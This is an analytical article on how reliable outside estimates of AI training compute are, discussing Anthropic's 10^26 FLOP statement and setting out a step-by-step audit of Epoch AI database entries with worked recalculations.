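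Readers also disagree about which models the statement covers. Vladimir Nesov, a forum user who estimates the size of leading models, thinks Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest model lines, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP without contradicting it. But Claude Fable 5 was the only Claude model to set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index in the first half of 2026. If McCandlish had such records in mind, Fable 5 would be an obvious candidate for a model below the limit. Anthropic could resolve the disagreement by publishing a training compute figure.

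The statement makes Anthropic look efficient, as a company that matches its competitors with less compute, and it supports Anthropic's position on regulation. When Anthropic backed SB 53, it described the threshold of 10^26 FLOP as a starting point. Since June 2026, it has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. McCandlish argues that the higher threshold misses capable models and already left an incident involving the platform Hugging Face outside the rules.

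On the other hand, the proposal would put more of Anthropic's own models under regulation. McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. A developer that only wanted to avoid regulation would have little reason to propose this. The statement is therefore credible as a rough upper limit, but the claim about greater efficiency is much weaker, because Anthropic doesn't know its competitors' figures.

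Kaplan suggests that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even with no limit on the pace of its internal research. If so, a database ranked by training compute could miss leading models even if every developer reported its totals honestly.

### Which estimates were too high

Anthropic's remark about overestimates doesn't name Epoch. Epoch's best-known Claude estimates are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. Anthropic released all three models before 2026, so its statement isn't direct evidence about the accuracy of those estimates. As of December 5, a day after the statement, Epoch doesn't appear to have published a reply or a revision.

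The remark fits Nesov's estimates better. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic pretrained the Opus 4 series with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter. After the statement, Nesov lowered both numbers, to 450 billion and 60. Operation counting gives:

- before: 6 × (650 × 10^9) × (78 × 10^12) = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP
- after: 6 × (450 × 10^9) × (27 × 10^12) = 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

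Nesov had worked backward from the price of using the models and Anthropic's likely profit margins. This requires a guess about how efficiently the chips run when they serve customers. Nesov now thinks that guess was too high, and lowering it halves the estimated chip-time. Nesov had also assumed 8-bit training and now assumes 16-bit, which halves the number of operations for the same chip-time. Together these changes explain the fourfold drop. Nesov also cut a forecast for Anthropic's next large model from 6 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

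Nesov adjusted the assumptions to fit Anthropic's limit, so the new estimate doesn't independently confirm it. Other combinations of assumptions would fit too. For example, 650 billion active parameters and 35 tokens per active parameter would give 8.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

The statement does give indirect evidence about Epoch's figure for Claude Opus 4. Nesov thinks the Opus models below the limit probably include versions 4.5 to 4.8. If Anthropic built any of these by continuing to train Opus 4, and its limit includes the earlier training, then Opus 4 also used less than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 would then be at least 50 percent too high. That would be a modest error for a Speculative entry, and the true figure could still lie in the narrower range Epoch considered likely.

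Anyone who assumed that training runs had grown in line with company spending would have greatly overestimated the compute used for these models. Epoch's Josh You calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilization, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, or 1.4 percent of that quarter's spending.

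### The earlier correction about Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic had corrected an outside estimate before. Willison (2025) quotes a note from Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, whom Anthropic contacted after he published an article on new models. The company told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model", that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that later models would be much bigger.

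This can't test Epoch's figure of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, because that figure is based on the same information about cost. Checking its accuracy would require an independent fact, such as the number of chip-hours.

The prediction of much bigger models is only loosely compatible with the later statement. A model could use almost three times as much compute as Epoch's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and still be below 10^26 FLOP. Some of the 2026 models may also have exceeded that limit.

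### What the loss figures add

Models built on the same base should have almost the same pretraining loss, because reinforcement learning comes later. In the figures that 机器之心 reproduces, GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, and o3 has 0.902. This supports SemiAnalysis' report that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o, and therefore supports counting their shared pretraining only once in a company's compute total.

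Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its later update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also share one value, 0.279, so they probably share a base model too. If they do, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's total must be at least as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's under Epoch's rules, but Epoch's figure for it is about 6 percent lower. The difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty, and it arises because Epoch estimated one model from test scores and the other from cost. But it shows that a new disclosure can reveal a conflict between entries without revealing either model's compute.

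The figures also support Epoch's decision not to impute compute for reasoning models. GPT-4.5's pretraining loss of 0.876 is lower than o3's, which fits the evidence that OpenAI used more compute to pretrain GPT-4.5. But o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-4.5 scores 137, so an estimate based on scores would probably rank the two models' pretraining compute in the wrong order.

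Loss comparisons work only within one company, because OpenAI measured loss on its own code and Anthropic's figures are on a different scale. A lower loss can also come from better algorithms, so loss alone can't be converted to FLOP.

### Tests from other developers

A few other estimates can be compared with figures that developers disclosed later. In June 2024, SemiAnalysis published a chart that put Llama 3.1 405B at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a month before Meta published its total. The table compares this estimate with Nesov's guess and two cases from other developers.

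| Estimate | Later disclosure | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch: 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1's main reinforcement learning stage | 101,000 chip-hours, or roughly 2 × 10^22 to 7 × 10^22 FLOP | 9 to 30 times too high |
| SemiAnalysis: 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.3 times too high |
| Nesov: 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 series | Under 10^26 FLOP for most 2026 Claude models | At least 3 times too high, if the limit covers the series |
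| Press article: 50 billion active parameters for Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 2.1 times too low |

The error is smallest for Llama 3.1, where outsiders already had most of the inputs. Meta had announced in April 2024 that it was training a model with more than 400 billion parameters, and that its smaller Llama 3 models had been trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Operation counting with those numbers gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 5 percent below the final figure. The error is largest for DeepSeek-R1, where Epoch had to guess a key input.

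Epoch sometimes revises its figures without waiting for disclosure. In early 2024 it estimated Google's Gemini Ultra at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and later lowered this to 5 × 10^25. Google has never published a total, so nobody outside the company knows whether the lower estimate is more accurate.

Three of the four estimates in the table were too high, but this is weak evidence that outside estimates are generally too high, because developers choose when to disclose. Anthropic could support a policy argument by saying that outsiders had guessed too high. A company that had used far more compute than people thought might have preferred not to correct them, especially if the true figure was above a legal threshold.

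## Checking a single entry from outside

Epoch publishes its sources and reasoning for many entries in the database, so anyone can repeat the calculation behind one of those figures and look for mistakes without waiting for a new disclosure.

### What Epoch publishes

The whole database is available as a CSV file, which opens in any spreadsheet program. According to Epoch AI's *Database updates*, the file syncs with the database daily, and readers who need changes made since the last sync can export the table on the website. Epoch often adds a model before its compute estimate, so a blank estimate may only mean that the staff haven't got to it yet.

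Four fields matter most for a check. The coverage numbers come from the *Records* page.

| Field | Models | Share of 3,731 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a source | 3,690 | 99% |
| Notes | 1,690 | 45% |
| Compute estimation method | 1,449 | 39% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |

Epoch AI gives a single coverage count for notes, with the compute note for Llama 2 70B as the example. This count is higher than the number of compute figures, so it doesn't show how many figures lack an explanation. The notes also vary in quality. Some contain a full calculation, but in the note for GPT-4o, Epoch says only that it estimated the model's compute from benchmark scores.

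DataHub's copy has two other useful columns, one for the date an entry was last changed and one for archived copies of its sources. DataHub lists the full file at about 21,600 rows, although Epoch had only about 3,500 models. It probably counted lines of text, and one entry can span many lines because the abstracts and notes contain line breaks. A script that treats each line as a model will also overcount.

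The dataset size field can also mislead, because its units vary between entries. *Compute-intensive models*, an online table of Epoch's largest entries up to March 2025, lists 1.5 trillion for Llama 2 70B and 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B. The first number is in words and the second in tokens. Epoch's 2024 guide told contributors to record words for language models, but many entries don't follow it. Using 1.5 trillion as D in 6ND would give 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 2 70B, 25 percent less than the correct token count gives.

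### An audit procedure

A reader can check an entry in five steps:

1. Save a dated copy of the entry, including its notes.
2. Open the linked source and confirm each input. Make sure it belongs to the right version of the model and the right stage of training.
3. Redo the arithmetic in the notes and compare the result with the recorded figure.
4. Estimate the compute with the other method, if the source gives enough detail.
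5. Compare both results with the recorded figure and the range its label allows.

The fourth step often fails because there is no utilization figure. The auditor can then divide the operation count by the maximum number of operations the chips could have performed in the reported time. A result of 30 to 50 percent is reassuring, while one above 100 percent is impossible. A result far below 30 percent suggests that the chip-hours include other work or that the token count is too low.

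In the last step, each result should be compared with the recorded figure, not just with the other result. Epoch sometimes records the geometric mean of its two estimates, which is the square root of their product. If the estimates differ by a factor of 9, each is within a factor of 3 of the mean, so both would fit a Confident label even though at least one must be wrong by a factor of 3 or more.

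### Llama 2 70B

Meta's documentation for Llama 2, reproduced in *LLaMA Model Card*, lists 1,720,320 chip-hours for the 70B version, matching Epoch's notes. It also lists 3,311,616 chip-hours for the whole family, but the three versions it covers add up to only 2,273,280. The rest presumably went to a 34-billion-parameter version mentioned in Epoch's notes. Using the family total by mistake would nearly double the 70B estimate.

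The arithmetic in the notes is correct. Operation counting again gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and the hardware calculation is:

(311.84 × 10^12) × 1,720,320 × 3,600 × 0.40 = 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP

Epoch recorded 8.1 × 10^23. It doesn't explain this number in the notes, but both the geometric mean and the ordinary average of the two results round to it. If Epoch had followed its stated preference for operation counting, it would have recorded 8.4 × 10^23, which is 4 percent more.

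The *Records* page is a confusing place to start. It shows the compute figure as "8.1e+0", or about eight operations, and the formula in the notes has lost its multiplication signs, so 6 × 70B × 2T appears as "670B2T". Both are correct in *Compute-intensive models*.

Epoch seems to have calculated the entry's utilization of 0.4192 from the compute estimate of 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so it can't serve as a check on that estimate. Meta's chip-hours for the smaller versions are more useful. Meta trained those versions on 2 trillion tokens too, so an auditor can use 6ND and the chip-hours to calculate the utilization for each.

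| Version | Chip-hours | Operation count | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 184,320 | 8.4 × 10^22 | 41% |
| 13B | 368,640 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 38% |
| 70B | 1,720,320 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 43% |

The three results are close together and in the normal range, as expected for one developer using one type of chip. If Meta had reported the wrong hours for the 70B version, its utilization would probably differ noticeably from the other two.

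The chip count is less reliable. Epoch's round figure of 1,000 is probably an approximation, since all of Meta's chip-hour figures are multiples of 1,024. The number of chips in a large cluster is often a power of two, and training would have taken exactly 70 days with 1,024 chips or 35 days with 2,048. This doesn't affect the compute estimate, which depends only on total chip-hours. But Epoch calculates the power draw, listed as 795,557 watts, from the number of chips, so it would be about twice as high with 2,048 chips.

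The entry passes easily. Both methods give results within 5 percent of the recorded figure, and the Confident label allows a factor of 3.

### The original Transformer

Epoch's documentation shows how to count operations, using the translation model from the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer as an example. The model has six encoder layers, which process the original sentence, and six decoder layers, which produce the translation. It represents each token as 1,024 numbers.

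Each attention block has 16 heads. Every head takes all 1,024 numbers as input and reduces them to 64 before comparing tokens. Epoch AI mistakenly sets the input to 64 as well, so it greatly underestimates the compute the attention blocks use.

| Part of the calculation | Epoch's FLOP | Corrected FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One attention block, per token | 2.6 × 10^6 | 8.5 × 10^6 |
| All 18 attention blocks, per token | 4.6 × 10^7 | 1.5 × 10^8 |
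| All 12 fully connected blocks, per token | 2.0 × 10^8 | 2.0 × 10^8 |
| Final layer, per token | 6.1 × 10^7 | 6.1 × 10^7 |
| Forward pass, per token | 3.1 × 10^8 | 4.2 × 10^8 |
| Whole training run | 7.0 × 10^18 | 9.3 × 10^18 |

The last row multiplies the forward pass by 3, to include the backward pass, and by 7.5 billion tokens (300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens). The correction raises the estimate by a third. The short formula 6ND supports the correction. It gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP with the paper's reported 213 million parameters.

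Epoch's documentation also calculates the number of parameters and gets about 215 million, which nearly matches the paper by coincidence, because two errors cancel out. The first is the same slip as before, and correcting only this slip raises the count to 268 million. The second is that Epoch counts three separate vocabulary tables of 30,000 tokens each, while the model uses one table for all three purposes. According to AlgoDaily's *Training Setup (Translation Tasks)*, the English-German version had a shared vocabulary of around 37,000 tokens. One table of that size has 38 million parameters, and the rest of the model has 176 million, for a total of 214 million.

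The paper's own compute figure is much higher, at 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. Its authors trained the model for 3.5 days on eight P100 chips, an NVIDIA model from 2016, and assumed a speed of 9.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s for each:

8 × 3.5 × 86,400 × (9.5 × 10^12) = 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP

This speed is close to the chip's peak for 32-bit numbers, so the result is roughly the most computation the chips could have done. The corrected operation count is 41 percent of that figure, an ordinary utilization, which explains the gap between the two.

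However, the hardware method can't reveal Epoch's error. Utilization of 40 percent and 30 percent are both reasonable assumptions. The first gives 9.2 × 10^18 FLOP, in line with the corrected count, and the second gives 6.9 × 10^18, in line with the mistaken one. Comparing the two methods is a good way to find a missing zero or a wrong chip, but an error of a third requires a line-by-line check.

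An auditor could also miscount the tokens. Each training step used about 25,000 tokens in the original language and another 25,000 in the translation, but the right number to use in 6ND is 25,000 per step. The original text passes through the encoder and the translation through the decoder, so it takes a pair of tokens, one from each side, to use the whole model about once. Counting all 50,000 would give 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP, and an auditor could miss the error because that result is close to the paper's figure.

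A mistake in a worked example doesn't mean that the database entry for the Transformer is wrong, since Epoch may have calculated the entry differently. An entry of about 7 × 10^18 FLOP could come from that mistake or from a hardware estimate at 30 percent utilization, so a reader would need to check the notes to tell which. In either case, the error would be far smaller than the margin of error for a Confident label.

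### Problems in other entries

The same steps turn up problems in several entries in *Compute-intensive models*. Epoch may have corrected some of them since March 2025.

| Entry | Recorded FLOP | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG 530B | 1.17 × 10^24 | The calculation in the notes gives 8.6 × 10^23 |
| TigerBot-70B | 1.02 × 10^24 | The notes put the added training at 2.1 × 10^23, but the fine-tuning field has 1.26 × 10^23 |
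| EXAONE 1.0 | 1.70 × 10^24 | The notes multiply by 300 million parameters, but the result requires 300 billion |
| Reka Flash | 6.3 × 10^23 | The hardware check leaves out utilization |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.22 × 10^24 | The figure averages two results that differ by a factor of 2.9 |
| Movie Gen Video | 1.65 × 10^24 | Epoch's mid-2025 list treats the model as just under 10^25 |

The recorded figure for EXAONE 1.0 is right given the inputs, and the only error is a typo in the note. The recorded figure for Megatron-Turing, a language model by Microsoft and NVIDIA, is 36 percent higher than its notes support. It is close to 8ND, so somebody may have counted a repeated forward pass, though there is nothing in the notes to confirm this.

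Epoch's hardware check does not confirm its estimate for Reka Flash. Epoch first calculated 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP from the model's size and data. It then multiplied 300 H100 chips by three weeks at peak speed, got 5.4 × 10^23 and concluded that the two results agreed. But no chip runs at its peak for three weeks. At 40 percent utilization, these chips would have done 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a third of the first estimate. That estimate could still be right, because the developer, Reka AI, said only that it used "several hundreds" of chips for "several weeks", which is too vague to confirm any figure. At the same utilization, 500 chips running for five weeks would have done about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

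For Llama 3.1 8B, operation counting gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and the hardware method gives 2.1 × 10^24. The reported chip-hours would imply a utilization of only 14 percent, compared with 38 to 43 percent for the 405B version, so at least one input is probably wrong or covers something else. Epoch recorded the geometric mean of the two estimates. For the earlier Llama 3 8B, which had the same size and token count, the two methods disagreed by a similar amount, but Epoch recorded the operation count. The newer model therefore appears to have used 70 percent more compute, but the difference comes entirely from how Epoch combined its estimates.

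Errors like this spread to models built on the same base. AI Singapore's SEA-LION V3 is a version of Llama 3.1 8B with further training on Southeast Asian languages. Its entry includes the base model's 1.22 × 10^24 FLOP and adds less than 1 percent for the new training. If the entry used the operation count for the base model instead, its total would be 40 percent lower.

The conflict over Movie Gen matters because Epoch used the model as a reference for OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2. The arithmetic in Movie Gen's entry is correct, but it uses 6ND for training samples of up to 73,728 tokens, which omits the compute for attention between tokens. For a model of this size, including it could double or triple the estimate for the last stage of training, but the total would stay below 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the entry is roughly right, Sora and Veo 2 would have needed several times as much compute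 as Movie Gen to pass 10^25 FLOP, and viewers' preference for their videos is weaker evidence that they did.

### A Speculative entry

Epoch's entry for Doubao-pro, a language model that ByteDance released in October 2024, has a complete calculation:

6 × (500 × 10^9) × (8.35 × 10^12) = 2.505 × 10^25 FLOP

The arithmetic is correct to the last digit, but the inputs are less certain. The parameter count comes from a post on Xueqiu, a Chinese investor forum, reporting that versions with 500 billion and 800 billion parameters were in training. The token count is based on a claim that ByteDance had about 500 terabytes of data and used about a tenth of it. Epoch converted the 50 terabytes at 167 million tokens per gigabyte, a rate that depends on the language and the tokenizer.

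An auditor can confirm that the post exists, that Epoch read it correctly and that the conversion is reasonable. The entry cites no public ByteDance document for the model's size or the amount of data, and it lists no chips, so the auditor can't use the hardware method. The auditor can still try other plausible assumptions. With 800 billion parameters, the estimate would be 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP. If ByteDance used a fifth of its data instead of a tenth, both this figure and Epoch's estimate would double. The Speculative label easily covers such changes, but nothing in the entry shows which assumption is right.

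The GPT-4 entry is better suited to this kind of check. It links to a notebook with the full calculation, which readers can rerun with their own assumptions, and its notes give a 90 percent interval of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Both ends are within a factor of 2.6 of the estimate, so the interval would fit a Confident label. Epoch still labels the entry Speculative, which seems wise, because the notebook calculates only the uncertainty that follows from its assumptions and can't show whether the leaked chip count behind them is genuine.

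An estimate that looks solid can also depend on a figure that can't be checked. Epoch labels its Grok-3 estimate "Confident". Its notes cite the training time on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, along with xAI's statements that Grok-2 used more compute than GPT-4 and that Grok-3 used around 15 times as much as Grok-2. To use those statements, Epoch relies on its own GPT-4 estimate, which it labels "Speculative". An auditor should therefore check whether the cluster evidence is enough to support the Grok-3 estimate on its own.

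Extra digits in these entries don't indicate precision. The table lists GPT-4o at 3.810001 × 10^25 FLOP and Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5.0000000001 × 10^25 FLOP, although both are rough estimates. The final digits may be an internal marker, but the table has no explanation for them.

### Epoch's own review

According to Epoch's 2024 guide, staff, contractors and volunteers could all submit models, and the database manager reviewed submissions from outsiders before adding them. Only the model's name and publication date were mandatory, so an entry could pass review without a compute figure.

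The guide asked reviewers to:

- complete any mandatory fields that were missing
- check whether the model was much larger or smaller than its peers, or used much more or less compute than others from the same year
- verify the values more precisely if the entry had a more confident label
- check that the calculations followed Epoch's guidelines

Epoch AI did not expect reviewers to "fully replicate" the work, though in the guide it advised them to spot-check new contributors' work thoroughly. Epoch hasn't published the results of its periodic spot checks, so outsiders don't know how many mistakes it found.

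Comparing an entry with other models from the same year can catch a figure that is a thousand times too high, but not the discrepancies above. Most of those are smaller than a factor of 3, and models from the same year differ by far more than that. The comparison may also flag unusual models whose figures are correct. For smaller errors, the best safeguard was a rule that contributors must write down their calculations and cite a source for each value. The guide told them to link to a notebook for calculations longer than about five terms.

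Epoch excluded entries marked "Unverified" (not yet reviewed) or "Wrong" from its table of notable models. But *Compute-intensive models* includes several Unverified entries, among them Llama 3.1 8B and SEA-LION V3. Their compute figures look like any others, so readers who ignore the label column would assume they had been reviewed.

Epoch now publishes less about how it reviews entries. The overview of its current documentation, whose citation was last updated in 2025, lists "auditing accuracy" among its subjects. But *Database updates*, the page on recurring work, describes only how staff add models, refresh citation counts and publish the files. Epoch may well still review entries as it did in 2024, or more thoroughly, but readers can't confirm this from the documentation.

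### Reporting a mistake

Epoch invites anyone who spots a mistake to e-mail its data team. A useful report would name the entry, quote the current value and notes, link to the source, and show the corrected calculation. The 2024 guide similarly asked for internal reports to include the reasoning and, ideally, a new estimate. A staff member would then compare the two values, correct the entry or mark it "Wrong", and reply.

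Epoch AI kept an earlier version of the data in a public spreadsheet, *Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning* (2022), and asked readers to leave a comment there if they noticed incorrect or missing values. It retired the spreadsheet in January 2024. An e-mail about an error reaches the right people just as well, but other readers can't see that someone has questioned a figure.

Outside readers can't easily see corrections. Epoch AI's changelog has three entries, all about documentation, field definitions or how the data is presented, and it doesn't list changes to individual models' entries. The column for the last change gives a date but not the old value or the reason, and the change may have been trivial, such as a new citation count. Researchers who publish results based on the database should therefore save the file they used, so they can compare it with a later copy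 and see which figures have changed. The notes may explain why.

### Whether another dataset is a second opinion

When several sites and reports give the same training compute figure, that is often not independent confirmation, because they all got the number from Epoch. Our World in Data, a widely used source of charts, credits Epoch for its training compute data. It helpfully uses Epoch's method field to identify reported figures, but the numbers are the same. Epoch also names the Stanford AI Index, an annual report on AI, among the publications that cite its research.

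Copies of Epoch's data can lose information. *Data Dictionary* documents an outside project that uses Epoch's May 2026 file of notable models. The project converts Epoch's confidence label into a rating of "high", "medium" or "low" for the quality of the compute estimate. But the label isn't specific to compute, so a good compute figure could get a low rating. Users of the project's data would also have to look up Epoch's definitions to learn that a "high" rating allows an error of a factor of 3.

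You can sometimes identify a number's source from its exact value. If a dataset lists 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 2 70B, the figure probably came from Epoch, because neither of the usual calculations gives that number on its own. A value of 3.810001 × 10^25 for GPT-4o would be even stronger evidence of copying.

Epoch also takes information from others. In its guide, it credits about ten sources with helping it find models, including Stanford's list of foundation models and the Akronomicon, a ranking of large models by the French company LightOn. Epoch's notes for Megatron-Turing use the Akronomicon's compute figure of 9,938 petaflop/s-days. This almost exactly equals 6ND for 530 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens, so LightOn probably used the same formula. If so, a 6ND calculation by Epoch that matched the figure would confirm only the multiplication.

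The same limit applies to researchers who do their own calculations with 6ND, as in the *UberWeb* paper. Their calculations could reveal an arithmetic slip in Epoch's work, like the one for the Transformer, but they use the same formula and published inputs.

A developer's own total is better evidence if the developer counted in a different way. DeepMind reported 6.31 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher, a 2021 language model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The short formula, 6ND, gives 5.0 × 10^23, so DeepMind evidently included operations that the formula leaves out. This 25 percent difference is better evidence of the formula's accuracy than an exact match would be, since an exact match usually means that the developer used 6ND too.

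Nobody appears to have published an independent recalculation of a large sample of Epoch's entries. A small outside group could draw entries at random from those with a compute figure, follow the five steps above, and publish every discrepancy along with the share of entries whose inputs it couldn't confirm. If it checked 60 entries and found no serious mistakes, the true rate of such mistakes would probably be below 5 percent.
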